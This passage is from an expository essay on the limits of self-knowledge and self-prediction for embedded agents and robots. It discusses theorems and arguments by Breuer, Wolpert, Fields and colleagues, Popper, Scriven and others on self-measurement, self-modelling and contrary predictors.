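The model is wrong from the moment the arm bends until the retraining ends. If the robot collected five samples a second, 1,000 samples would take more than three minutes and 10,000 would take more than half an hour, not counting the training. The robot also has to detect the change. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) suggests comparing the motion the model predicts with the motion a camera on the robot records. But a robot standing still has no motion to compare, so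 it might not detect a broken leg until it next tries to walk. It might never detect a dent that affects its motion by less than the model's usual error.

These models cover the body's shape and how it moves, but leave out the battery's condition, the motors' temperature, and the computer that runs the model. They reflect a worn bearing only once it changes how the robot moves.

They also depend on sensors, which are hardware too. If a tilt sensor on the four-legged robot came loose and read five degrees too high, the program would search for a body that leans five degrees, and might infer that an undamaged leg had become shorter.

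## Limits on measuring oneself from inside

Replacing a robot's loose tilt sensor with a better one can correct some errors in its measurements of itself. Other limits on self-knowledge would remain however good the sensors were, because the agent is part of what it measures.

### States that look the same to the observer

Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or involve chance.

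The observer can be any physical thing that records a result in its own state, such as a dial. As *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains, the state of the whole system determines the state of the observer, so a measurement from inside is a mapping from states of the whole to states of the observer. Except in trivial cases, this mapping takes at least two states of the whole to the same state of the observer, so the observer can't tell them apart. The argument compares states at a single moment, so it holds whatever laws govern how the system changes over time.

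Suppose a system has three switches, and the observer consists of the first two. The whole system has eight states and the observer has four, so each state of the observer is consistent with two states of the whole. The observer measures the third switch by copying its position onto the second. The second and third switches then agree, so the whole can be in only four states, and the observer's two switches distinguish all of them. The observer has a complete record of the system until the third switch moves.

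Breuer's conclusion therefore depends on assuming that some different states of the whole look the same from inside the part. Here, those are states in which the second and third switches are set differently. The assumption is safe for an ordinary instrument, which has fewer parts that can vary than the system around it. But a designer can make it fail, as with the same condition in the counting result for stores. In the machine with a mirrored store, each half determines the other, so no two reachable states look the same from inside either half.

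This works only at the level of bits, because different physical states of the memory can encode the same bits. It also works only for the machine itself, because to distinguish every state of the room around it, the machine would have to change whenever anything in the room changed.

Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, describes Breuer's result as showing that an observer has different states that it can't itself distinguish. This is true if the observer keeps its record in only part of itself. If the whole observer counts as the record, any two different states have different records, so Breuer's argument doesn't produce a pair that the observer can't distinguish. But being in a state may not amount to measuring it. This is the old question of whether a machine's own bits can count as part of its self-model.

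Quantum mechanics makes the assumption harder to avoid. When two particles are entangled, their joint state involves more than their separate states. Two different joint states can give the same odds for every measurement on either particle alone and differ only in how the results for the two particles match up. If one of the particles belongs to the observer, the observer's own state is the same in both cases. Breuer concluded that an observer can't measure correlations of this kind between itself and an outside system. Linking the observer to the rest of the system worked for the switches, but it doesn't help here because both joint states may already link the particles as tightly as possible.

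In *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996), Breuer applied his results to the puzzle of why people only ever see one outcome when they measure a particle. Quantum theory seems to leave the particle and the measuring instrument in a superposition, a combination of several outcomes. He argued that the instrument can't determine whether the joint system is in a superposition or in an ordinary statistical mixture of outcomes, and may systematically mistake one for the other.

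This application is disputed. Averaged over many runs, the instrument's state is the same whether the whole is in a mixture or a superposition. In any single run, though, a mixture gives the instrument a definite reading and a superposition doesn't, so the instrument's state differs between the two. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* reports that Breuer accepted this for single runs. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* goes further and denies that matching averages would stop an observer from telling the two apart over many runs. The dispute is partly about what counts as the observer's state. According to *Restrictions on Information Transfer in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse*, Breuer regarded the part's state as real in its own right, although it describes the whole incompletely. The dispute doesn't affect the classical argument about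 switches.

### Questions that a device must get wrong

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts from the answers a device gives. He considers every complete history of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device has a setup, $X$, which covers everything about how it is prepared, including its program and the question put to it, and a conclusion, $Y$, which is either yes or no.

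Let $\Gamma$ be some quantity in the world, such as the temperature at noon. The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$ that the quantity can take, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?" In every history with that setup,

$$Y = \text{yes} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \Gamma = \gamma.$$

If the quantity has only two values, such as frozen and liquid, the device needs one setup for "Is it frozen?" and another for "Is it liquid?" The definition doesn't depend on the order of events, so it covers prediction, observation and memory.

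The smallest example needs only two histories. The device is a lamp that is on in one history and off in the other, where on means yes and off means no. The question is whether the lamp is off. If the lamp is on, its answer is yes, which is wrong. If it is off, its answer is no, which is also wrong. A question of this kind can be asked about any device's own conclusion, so no device can infer everything.

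One can disguise the question as one about the future of the universe. In Wolpert's example, the laws of physics are deterministic and a computer has to make a prediction at noon. Each state the universe could be in at noon with "yes" on the computer's display leads to a particular state at one o'clock. The computer has to predict whether the universe at one o'clock will be outside the set of those later states. If the display shows "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it shows "no", the universe will be outside, so the computer is wrong either way. Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to think that perfect knowledge of the present would allow perfect prediction of the future.

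More computing power doesn't help, because the definition puts no limit on how the device reaches its conclusion. In an earlier paper, *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*, Wolpert says that his results hold even for an infinitely fast computer with unlimited time. They hold even if the computer has the correct answer in advance. For example, a programmer can store the true statement "the lamp will be off" in the lamp's memory, but the lamp would have to turn on to report it, which would make it false.

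The lamp example also shows that the agent may lose very little. Anyone who looks at the lamp can tell whether it is off, and a second lamp could report it correctly. No information is missing, whereas in Breuer's theorem the observer's state leaves something out. The lamp fails only because it has to answer in a fixed code, using the same on-or-off state that the question is about. Wolpert acknowledges that many of his results come from requiring the device to answer every question of the form "Is it this value?"

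Aerts's own proof that no observer can perfectly observe its own state relies heavily on a similar requirement. Aerts calls an observation of a property perfect if it gives the right answer whatever state the observed thing is in. He also requires that an observer able to test for a yes-or-no property has another state in which its yes and no answers are swapped. He then asks the observer to observe whether its own observation is perfect. In the swapped state it should answer no. But that answer would be correct, which makes the observation perfect, so the answer should have been yes.

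Aerts requires the swapped state because an observer hasn't observed a property if it would have got the same result without that property. This is true, but an instrument can meet that standard without a swapped state. A fuel warning light does so by coming on when the tank is nearly empty and staying dark otherwise. The proof therefore doesn't seem to cover an agent that always uses the same code for its answers. Even where the proof applies, Aerts allows that an observer may have a high probability of observing many properties correctly, but it can't observe whether it did so perfectly. A second observer could check the first, but would have the same problem with its own observations.

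### Two devices that observe each other

Although a second lamp can report on the first, Wolpert proves that two monitors in an agent generally cannot keep track of each other. He illustrates this with a grid of purple and yellow particles, each pointing up or down. The smallest version has four possible worlds. The purple device's setup picks the row, and the yellow device's setup picks the column. Each device's conclusion is the direction of its own particle, with up meaning yes.

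| | Yellow setup 1 | Yellow setup 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Purple setup 1** | purple up, yellow up | purple down, yellow down |
| **Purple setup 2** | purple up, yellow down | purple down, yellow up |

The particles always match in the top row, so purple setup 1 correctly answers "Does yellow point up?" They always differ in the bottom row, so purple setup 2 correctly answers "Does yellow point down?" The purple device therefore infers the yellow one.

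The yellow device can infer the purple one only if the particles always match in one column and always differ in another. Each column has one match and one difference, so the yellow device fails. No other arrangement would let both devices succeed, on a grid of any size, because the purple device needs a row with only matches and the yellow device needs a column with only differences. The particles would have to both match and differ in the cell where that row and column cross.

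The earlier paper's proof also relies on two computers rather than one that refers to itself, and Wolpert compares the proof to the liar paradox. To get a result about a single computer, he assumes only that it isn't so powerful that no equally powerful computer could exist elsewhere in the universe.

The proof about the grid works only if every combination of setups is possible. Two parts of the same agent may not be independent enough for that. Suppose a single switch sets both monitors, so that their lights always match when the switch is in one position and always differ when it is in the other. Each monitor can then answer both questions about the other.

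Wolpert also proves that three devices can infer one another in a circle, even if any two of them can be set up independently. Suppose each of three monitors has two settings: one makes its light match the next monitor's, and the other makes it differ. The number of monitors set to differ must be even, or the first light would have to differ from itself. The agent can choose any two settings freely, which determines the third. Each monitor can still answer both whether the next light is on and whether it is off, so an agent's parts can observe one another in a circle if their settings are coordinated.

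In a stronger relation, one device can emulate another under every possible setup. For each of the second device's setups, the first needs two setups that force the second into it, one that makes their conclusions match and one that makes them differ. To emulate a device with 1,000 setups, the first device therefore needs at least 2,000.

Wolpert treats a computer at two different times as two devices, which are copies of each other if they can run the same computations. A finite device would need twice as many setups as its copy to emulate it in the strong sense. It has exactly as many, so a finite agent can't emulate its later self in this sense. But Wolpert proves that a finite device can infer its copy's conclusion in the ordinary sense, so the agent may still be able to tell what its later self will conclude.

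### Adding a part that monitors the rest

Many designs for AI systems include a component that watches or adjusts the others. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* that such a component can't give the system a complete representation of itself.

In one model, a finite system interacts weakly with its environment, so each has its own internal state. Everything that passes between them goes through a boundary of $N$ quantum bits, which each side alternately writes and reads. The boundary is a mathematical device and needn't be a physical surface. It holds far less information than either side.

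The system needs what physicists call a reference frame to get anything meaningful from the boundary. This is a built-in standard that gives a measurement its meaning, as a metre stick does for length. In the simplest case, the number of bits needed to specify a frame that reads $m$ bits grows as $m^2 \log_2 m$. If the number is exactly $m^2 \log_2 m$, a frame that reads 8 bits takes 192 bits to specify.

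Fields and colleagues' main theorem is that a system can't use any of its reference frames to determine that frame's own size, the number of bits it reads, or its full input-output behaviour. The system can't determine these for its other frames either, and one component can't determine them for another. A monitor therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the rest of the agent is across a boundary from it, like any other outside system.

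The proof that a frame can't determine its own size is that it reads fewer bits than it has internal parts, and so can't count them. This doesn't seem to follow, because eight bits can represent every number up to 255, so it doesn't take 192 bits to count to 192.

A theorem by Edward Moore, which Fields and colleagues also use, gives better support. Moore considered a black box, a machine that one can study only by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. He showed that no finite series of such tests can determine what function the box computes. For example, if a box with one button has lit up at each of a million presses, it might still stay dark at the next.

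But an agent may know more about itself than its inputs and outputs. If the box is deterministic and has at most 1,000 internal states, it must have returned to an earlier state by the thousandth press, so a light that has come on at all 1,000 presses will come on at every later one. An agent that knows the size of its memory can likewise put a limit on the number of tests it needs, although for any realistic memory that number would be impractically large.

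The model also treats an agent's parts as black boxes to one another, which doesn't describe most computers very well. The example machine's processor can fetch any bit in memory, so it can read the entire memory even though only a few bits may pass between the two at a time.

Fields and colleagues could reply that the processor receives only what the memory returns, and might not notice if that were false. This is correct, but it concerns whether an agent can check a self-model, not whether it can have one. They accept that systems can have models of themselves under their theorem. In their view, the theorem prevents a system from using its own observations to build or test such models. A designer could still give an agent a correct and complete description of its code, much as von Neumann's machine starts with a tape that someone else has written.

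An agent can use observations to find errors in its self-model and to support a rough model of its shape, but not to show that a model is complete. The four-legged robot from Cornell, for example, tested its self-model by moving and found that one of its legs had become shorter.

Fields and colleagues also argue that if one component can't determine how another behaves, it can't act specifically to change that behaviour into something else. This doesn't follow, since a machine that stamps coins can produce the right design every time without any means of inspecting it. In Wolpert's terms, a device "semi-controls" a quantity if it can force the quantity to take any of its possible values, and controls it only if the device's conclusion about the value is also guaranteed to be correct. The argument of Fields and colleagues might rule out control, but not semi-control. When a computer starts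 up, for instance, a small program usually succeeds in loading a larger one into memory.

They also apply the theorem to artificial neural networks. During training, a network alternates between processing inputs and adjusting its connections, and a separate component switches it between these modes. Fields and colleagues hold that no network can represent to itself which mode it is in. They say that sending it a signal indicating the mode would have no effect, because the signal would be constant within each mode. But a signal that is always 1 in training and always 0 in use would distinguish the two modes. Whether the network uses the signal depends on its design and training, not on the theorem.

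Their argument about prediction is stronger. They argue that any model a system implements will be incomplete, in the sense that the system can receive inputs it couldn't have predicted, and that adding more layers of monitoring won't change this. If the system's predictions ever became perfect, they argue, it and its environment would be entangled and no longer be two separate things. This last step depends heavily on their quantum model, but it isn't surprising that a finite system can't anticipate everything that might happen to it.

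### What an agent may still know

These theorems are about every possible state or every possible question. Breuer's theorem guarantees that some pair of states looks the same to the observer, but not that the difference between them matters. Wolpert points out that his limits are often irrelevant, because people usually care about particular questions. He proves that for any single quantity there is a device that infers it, and, under certain conditions, that one device can infer a whole list. (The proof shows only that such a device is logically possible, not that anyone could build it.)

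*Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) suggests that no system with more than one property can express all of its own properties. It uses a generalised form of Georg Cantor's theorem that a collection always has more subsets than members. Two bits, for example, have four possible states. Each yes-or-no property of the bits corresponds to the set of states in which the answer is yes. There are sixteen such sets, so four states can't provide a separate label for each property. But a machine that can read both bits can work out any of the sixteen properties when asked, as long as it writes the answer somewhere else.

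Suppose a delivery robot needs to know only whether its battery is above 20 percent, whether its arm is attached, and whether its memory is nearly full. Three bits can record the answers. The robot can't distinguish two battery charges that differ by one electron, but both will nearly always be on the same side of the 20 percent mark. None of the three questions is about the bit that records its answer, so the problem with the lamp doesn't arise.

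A robot can't establish from its own readings alone that its battery gauge is accurate. It needs a technician with another gauge, or some other check that doesn't depend on the robot's gauge.

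## Popper's argument and the self-prediction debate

Karl Popper argued that no machine can predict all of its own future. His argument is about questions such as whether the delivery robot will turn left or right at the next corner. A technician with a second gauge can tell the robot how full its battery is now, but neither that gauge nor the robot's own shows which way it will turn.

Popper made the argument in a two-part 1950 article, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, and returned to it in his book *The Open Universe*. The book came out in 1982, but according to its review in the London Review of Books, the text had reached its published form by 1962.

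### The claim Popper wanted to refute

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. As Rummens and Cuypers note in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010), Popper separated this metaphysical claim from the scientific claim that someone could predict what happens. His argument is about the second claim, which he called "scientific" determinism. It holds that a predictor within the world could calculate any future event to any desired precision.

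The phrase "from within" makes the claim much stronger. Laplace's predictor had perfect knowledge of the present, and its location did not matter. Popper's predictor is a physical thing, which he describes, in a passage Takács quotes in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (2025), as knowing all the laws, being able to do all the relevant mathematics, and being part of the system it tries to predict. He considered this the right standard because the physicist Werner Heisenberg's case against determinism, which rests on the limits of measurement, also assumes it. Popper argued that classical physics fails by the same standard.

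Popper's version of the claim begins "For every physical event there exists a predictor", which allows a different predictor for each event. Showing that a machine can't predict itself therefore doesn't refute the claim, because another machine might predict it. Popper answered that once a machine acquires information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on the predictor's behaviour. The two then form one larger system, and the predictor has to predict itself. Avoiding this would require what Popper called a "one-way membrane", which lets information about the machine out but no influence in.

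A perfect membrane of this kind probably can't exist, but good enough ones are common. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of an astronomer whose calculations have a tiny gravitational effect on Jupiter, which the astronomer can safely ignore. A technician could likewise copy the robot's memory, run the copy on a faster computer in another building, and find out which way the robot will turn. The forecast will hold as long as nobody tells the robot. Popper's reply therefore works against prediction to any desired precision, but not against most useful forecasts.

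### Three reasons why a machine cannot predict itself

Popper's reasons usually go by the names of Tristram Shandy, Gödel and Oedipus.

A machine that tries to describe everything it does falls further and further behind, because describing is one of the things it does. Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, has the same problem, since he takes a year to write about the first day of his life. Popper made a similar point about prediction in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where he wrote that a predictor can arrive at its own future results only after the event.

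Suppose one machine has to predict what an identical machine will print after an hour of calculation. If the only way to find out is to do the calculation, the first machine also needs an hour, so if both start together, the prediction comes no earlier than the printout. But some calculations have shortcuts. A machine that counts from 0 to 999 can calculate what its count will be 100 steps later by adding 100 to its present count. So the Tristram Shandy argument applies only to machines, or parts of machines, that have no shortcut for predicting their own future states.

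No shortcut can let an agent predict in full the theory it will discover tomorrow. If it could make that prediction, it would already have the theory today and so couldn't discover it tomorrow. Popper used this argument against attempts to predict the growth of knowledge.

The argument from Gödel relies on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. According to Rummens and Cuypers, Popper imagined asking a machine to predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question. The question is whether all the information it will then hold is consistent. The machine can't decide this question, so Popper concluded that it can't make the prediction either, although the prediction is about a physical event.

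Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine would reject such questions and print an error message, which is easy to predict. A simpler objection is that anyone with a fast enough copy of the machine can find out whether the machine prints an answer by noon by running the copy. The machine can't do this for itself because it lacks the time. This is the Tristram Shandy problem again, and Gödel's theorem doesn't seem to add anything to it.

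Popper used the name "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. In the Greek legend, Oedipus's father abandons him because of a prophecy that Oedipus will kill him, so Oedipus doesn't recognise his father when they meet, and kills him. *Popper e o “efeito Édipo”*, an article in Portuguese, discusses the effect as part of a dispute about whether the human sciences are fundamentally different from the natural sciences. It places Popper among those who thought they aren't, which fits with his applying the effect to machines. When a machine stores information about its own state, its state changes, so the information may no longer be true, even if it came from a perfectly informed helper.

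The three names match Rummens and Cuypers's summary of the 1950 article fairly well. Rummens and Cuypers list the Gödel argument, a claim that a predictor can't describe its own act of describing, and a claim that it can't contain enough information about itself. The last claim is narrower than the usual Oedipus effect, since it doesn't involve prophecies that people act on.

Rummens and Cuypers read a passage near the end of Popper's 1950 article as an admission that his arguments are not fully convincing. Even so, according to Takács, Popper took them to suggest that the universe as a whole is indeterministic. That conclusion goes too far, because the future can be completely fixed even if nobody inside the universe can calculate it in time.

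### A brain that learns its own future

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, asked what happens when a person hears a forecast of their own choice. He supposed that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork, and that observers can read its state without disturbing it and calculate what the person will do. Their forecast can be perfectly correct if they keep it secret.

If the brain is mechanical, coming to believe something changes it, so a description of the brain that was correct beforehand becomes incorrect once its owner believes it. The observers could instead write a description that would be correct if the owner believed it. But that description is incorrect unless the owner believes it, so the owner makes no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that no single account of the owner's choice is binding on both the observers and the owner, and that the choice is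 "logically indeterminate" for the owner until it is made.

The argument is convincing for a complete description of the brain, because every new belief changes some detail of the brain. It is much weaker for a prediction of what the person will do. For example, "She will order the soup" can be true before she hears it and remain true afterwards, if she wants soup.

Takács adapts the argument to self-prediction. In his example, Peter has a computer that stores the laws of nature, $L$, and all the facts about his brain, $S$. The computer deduces his decision, $P$, and shows it to him. Once Peter has read $P$, the facts about his brain include his knowledge of $P$, so the old forecast may be wrong and the computer must compute a new one, $P'$. Reading $P'$ changes his brain again. Takács concludes that Peter can never get a forecast that is still up to date once he has read it.

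If $S$ includes the computer, the monitor and Peter's habit of reading it, then $L$ and $S$ already imply his reading $P$, and there is nothing to add. If $S$ leaves them out, the computer has predicted what Peter would do if he had not looked. The endless series of corrections appears only because each forecast leaves out its own effect. The question is whether any forecast would still be true after Peter read it.

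### The contrary agent

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described an agent for whom no such forecast exists. He called it contrapredictive, meaning that it values being unpredictable more than the difference between its best and worst options. Suppose it values two options at 10 and 4 and gets a bonus of 7 for surprising the predictor. If the predictor expects it to take the better option, it will prefer the worse one, which gives it $4 + 7 = 11$ instead of 10.

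Scriven's agent has all the predictor's information, so it can work out the forecast without hearing it. If the information implies that it will go left, it goes right. Scriven inferred that the predictor's information must imply either a false prediction or none. He considered this stronger than the familiar point that announcing a forecast can make it false, because a predictor can avoid that problem by keeping the forecast secret, but here it can't rationally make a forecast at all.

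Scriven pointed out exceptions to this result. An agent may be predictable if it is wrong about what the predictor knows. Also, if an agent can only go left or right, and one predictor expects left while another expects right, the agent can't prove both wrong.

In 1966 David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected that Scriven had given both sides enough time to finish their calculations without showing that this is possible. The predictor has to work through the agent's reasoning, which includes the agent's simulation of the predictor. The agent has to work through the predictor's reasoning, which includes the predictor's simulation of the agent. Suppose each needs at least one step more than the other takes:

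$$t_P \ge t_A + 1 \quad\text{and}\quad t_A \ge t_P + 1.$$

No two numbers satisfy both conditions, so at least one side doesn't finish. If the agent runs out of time, it has to act on some default, which a faster predictor can foresee. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on early computers, also argued in 1971 that the outcome depends on speed.

This is a good objection to Scriven's version, in which the agent has to reproduce the forecast by itself, but it fails if the predictor has to reveal the forecast. Takács describes a superintelligent predictor that must press a blue or a red button at 11:59 to say which of two bulbs will be lit at noon. A simple circuit detects which button the predictor pressed and lights the other bulb. The circuit doesn't calculate anything, so the predictor's speed makes no difference.

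### Predictors inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers use a version of this case to explain what goes wrong. They give the predictor unlimited knowledge and computing power, so that none of Popper's practical obstacles remain. Let $U_0$ be the initial state of a deterministic universe, $P$ the prediction that the predictor prints, and $A$ the action it is trying to predict. Both $P$ and $A$ are physical events, so the initial state determines both of them:

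$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0).$$

The prediction $P$ is correct only if it equals the action $A$. This makes three equations for two unknowns, which may have no solution. For example, if the possible actions are 0 and 1, a contrary agent chooses $A = 1 - P$, which never equals $P$.

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish embedded predictability, the ability to predict from inside the universe, from external predictability, which belongs to an observer outside it. The outside observer's prediction, $P^*$, is not an event in the universe, so it is a third unknown, and the observer can always set $P^* = A$.

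Suppose the inside predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. The contrary agent will then choose 1. Both the outside observer and the inside predictor can predict this, but if the inside predictor prints 1, the agent will choose 0. Its printed answer must therefore be wrong, even though it isn't missing any information. Wolpert's lamp, which could not correctly report that it was off, fails in much the same way.

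The philosopher Victor Gijsbers doesn't think being outside the universe helps a predictor. As Takács reports his argument, an outside observer also has to use some procedure to make its prediction. If a device in the universe can carry out the same procedure, it can do the opposite of whatever the procedure predicts, even if nobody tells it the prediction.

Gijsbers derives this from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. The same construction works for predictions of output. Suppose a program $H$ could always predict whether a given program will print 0 or 1. One can then write a program $D$ that obtains its own text (by Kleene's recursion theorem), runs $H$ on that text, and prints the opposite of what $H$ predicts, so $H$ is wrong about $D$.

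Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects that the halting problem is about what a program will do over unlimited time. One can always predict what a deterministic program will have done after a million steps by running it for a million steps. The paradox is about an action at a known time, so Syrakos thinks Turing's theorem is irrelevant to it.

He is right about the theorem, but the construction also works with a deadline. If $H$ needs 1,000 steps to predict $D$, then $D$ can run $H$ and do the opposite in slightly more than 1,000 steps. If $D$ has to act before $H$ would finish, it can't complete its simulation of $H$ and must do something else, which $H$ can predict correctly. Gijsbers is therefore right about any procedure the device can complete in time. But Rummens and Cuypers are also right that an outside observer can predict the device if the observer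 has more time than the device.

Takács takes Gijsbers's argument to show that no deterministic system can ever be predicted, but Turing's proof shows only that no single program can predict every program. For each program $D$ constructed in the proof, a slower program can predict $D$ correctly.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Economists and political scientists faced a practical version of the problem, which was whether a pollster can publish a correct forecast if voters react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, showed in 1954 that this is often possible.

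Suppose that if a pollster publishes the forecast that a candidate will get a share $p$ of the vote, the candidate actually gets $0.3 + 0.5p$. A forecast of 0.5 produces a result of 0.55, and a forecast of 0.8 produces 0.7. To find the forecast that comes true, the pollster solves

$$p = 0.3 + 0.5p,$$

which gives $p = 0.6$. This forecast is a fixed point. The voters do react to the forecast, but it is correct because it takes their reaction into account.

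This works for any reaction that varies continuously with the forecast. A forecast of 0 can't be higher than the result, and a forecast of 1 can't be lower. Because the result doesn't jump as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal somewhere.

Scriven pointed out that real voters may change their behavior abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose a candidate would get 55 percent without any forecast, but a tenth of all voters abandon the candidate if the forecast is above 50 percent. Any forecast above 50 percent then produces 45 percent, and any other forecast produces 55 percent, so no forecast is correct. If only 3 percent of all voters reacted this way, a forecast of 52 percent would come true.

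The range of possible results also matters. In one of Syrakos's examples, a student has to predict when a pencil will hit the ground, and must indicate the prediction by holding the pencil for that many seconds before dropping it. A pencil takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, so if the student holds it for $p$ seconds, it lands at about $p + 0.45$ seconds. The landing time varies smoothly with the prediction but is always later than predicted, so no prediction can be correct.

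A contrary agent with only two options has no fixed point because there is nothing between yes and no. If the agent instead has to set a dial somewhere from 0 to 1, and always sets it to $1 - p$, the forecast 0.5 comes true. (An agent that randomises between yes and no can provide a middle value too, if the forecast is a probability.)

Rummens and Cuypers think that when an action depends on a forecast of it, there will generally be no solution, and that cases with a solution are exceptional. Counting suggests the opposite. An agent with two possible actions can react to a forecast according to four rules: always choose 0, always choose 1, do what the forecast says, or do the opposite. Only the last rule has no correct forecast. With $n$ possible actions, there are $n^n$ rules, and the share without a correct forecast is

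$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^n,$$

which is 30 percent for three actions and never exceeds about 37 percent. Nobody builds agents by picking rules at random, so these figures don't say how common contrary agents are. But they do show that contrariness is not the normal result of letting an agent see a forecast.

To find a correct forecast, the predictor has to know how the agent will react to it. Scriven noted that Simon's pollster knows two things the voters don't: how they would have voted without a forecast, and how the forecast will change their votes. He thought a single voter rich enough to find out both could make the forecast wrong. This is true if the forecast gives the exact number of votes, because one person can change that number, but a forecast to the nearest percent would usually still be correct.

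### Is a contrary agent needed?

Most of these failures depend on an agent or a device that does the opposite of what someone predicts. In *The Open Universe*, an article with the same title as Popper's book, Ismael argues that the problem affects anything that acts in the world it represents. She imagines a computer that holds all our factual knowledge and answers any question about physical facts. Someone asks it whether the answer it is about to display will be "no". Like Wolpert's lamp, it will be wrong whichever answer it gives, though it could answer correctly at any other time.

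Some sentences work the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* cites the philosopher D. J. O'Connor's example "I am not speaking now", which is consistent but can't be true when someone says it.

Ismael calls this negative interference between what the computer does and what it represents. Interference can also be positive. If someone asks the computer which word it is about to display, any word it displays is the correct answer.

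She also argues that people are always exposed to negative interference, because they can use any prediction about their own future as a reason to do something else. In her view, this prevents them from treating the future as knowable in advance. But being able to overturn a prediction doesn't make someone likely to do it. A person who predicts that she will brush her teeth tonight could prove herself wrong, but she has no reason to, so her prediction will probably come true. Ismael's argument better explains why a forecast of one's own action doesn't feel binding.

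Syrakos and Takács disagree about what the paradox shows. Syrakos uses the example of a row of dominoes. A heavy block fits into either of two slots near the last domino. In one slot it holds the domino up, and in the other it leaves the domino free to fall. To signal that the domino will fall, the predictor must put the block in the slot that holds it up, and to signal that it will stand, in the other slot. Without the word "predict", the task is just to make the domino fall while something is holding it up, or to make it stand when nothing is. Syrakos concludes that the contradiction is in the signalling rule, and that the paradox shows nothing about determinism.

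Takács concludes that the paradox refutes determinism. Much of the disagreement between Takács and Syrakos is about definitions. Takács, following Popper, defines scientific determinism to include predictability from within, so a single contrary device is enough to refute it. Syrakos uses determinism to mean that the past and the laws fix the future. A contrary device can't refute this, because it relies on those laws to work.

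Syrakos also agrees with Popper that a machine can't predict itself, even if no part of it acts contrary to the prediction. Suppose a machine's memory at any time $t$ represents its state at time $2t$. Its state at $2t$ includes a memory that represents its state at $4t$, and so on, so its present memory would contain infinitely many of its future states. Syrakos considers this impossible for a finite memory unless the machine is idle.

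A simple counter can represent its own future state. Suppose a four-bit counter starts at 0, adds 1 at every step, and returns to 0 after 15. At step 5 it holds 0101, the binary form of 5. Moving each digit one place to the left, dropping the first and adding a 0 at the end gives 1010, or 10, which is the number it will hold at step 10. The same rule works at every step. At step 11 the counter holds 1011, and the rule gives 0110, or 6, which is what it will hold at step 22. The counter changes at every step, but its memory always represents its state at twice the current step number. This is possible because it has only sixteen states and repeats them in the same order forever.

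Syrakos's argument therefore doesn't cover every machine. It is more persuasive for a machine whose future has no simple pattern, so that it can determine its later states only by going through all the earlier ones. He describes such a machine as trying to outpace itself, which is Popper's Tristram Shandy argument without the claim that it applies to everything.

### What carries over to a finite embedded agent

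Popper's argument is relevant because his predictor, like any embedded agent, is physical and part of what it predicts. However, he requires the predictor to predict any event in its future, to any desired precision, and to finish before the event happens. An agent that fails this test might still predict a great deal about itself.

The part of Popper's argument about time applies best to a finite agent. Calculation takes time, and without a shortcut the agent can't know a result before calculating it. The exceptions are the parts of its future that follow a simple pattern, such as the count in the example machine. The Gödel argument doesn't apply, because what a finite machine will have printed by a given time is always decidable. The Oedipus effect always applies to the agent's memory, because storing a forecast changes that memory, but it applies to the agent's actions only if the change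 leads the agent to act differently.

None of this prevents an agent from holding a description of its fixed code, since that involves no prediction. But if an agent will rewrite its code and needs a long calculation to work out the new version, it can't have that version before the calculation finishes, just as it can't already have a theory that it will only discover later.

A record of the agent's present state is not a prediction, so the argument about time applies only if the agent tries to record every step it takes, including the recording. The Oedipus effect does apply, but only as the familiar problem of updating a self-model, so Popper's argument adds no further obstacle. The agent can solve the updating problem by reading the model directly instead of describing it.

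To forecast its complete working state, an agent must either find a shortcut or simulate itself faster than it runs, and it needs enough memory to store the forecast. If the forecast must stay in memory until the time it describes, it must also describe itself. An agent that uses all its memory for unpredictable work cannot make such a forecast. Popper was right on this point, although the lack of memory is at least as important as the reasons he gave.

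The agent's next action is much easier to forecast, because there may be only a few possibilities. Suppose the example machine's program tells it to write down a 0 or a 1 at step 100 and to output that number at step 200. From step 100 onwards, it has a correct forecast of its output, which takes up one bit. People do the same when they make a plan and keep to it. The forecast comes true because the agent acts on it, which makes it a case of Ismael's positive interference. (Something could still happen at step 150 to stop the machine, and no amount of self-knowledge would reveal that in advance.)

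An agent that hasn't decided yet has a harder time predicting its choice. If it decides by comparing all its options, and can predict the outcome only by making the same comparison, it will have made the decision by the time it has the forecast. It can still make a forecast from past experience with less computation. Someone who has ordered coffee on 99 of the last 100 mornings can be fairly sure of doing so tomorrow without thinking about it. Such a forecast lacks the certainty that Popper's opponents promised, but agents often don't need it.

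Even a contrary agent can have a correct forecast of its next action if it keeps the forecast where the contrary part can't read it. Suppose the example machine stores two notes about its next output. Its program reads the first note and outputs the opposite, but never reads the second. If the first note is 0, the output will be 1, so a second note of 1 is a correct forecast. That forecast would fail only if someone changed the program to read the second note and output its opposite instead.

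## Formal agents that include themselves in their world

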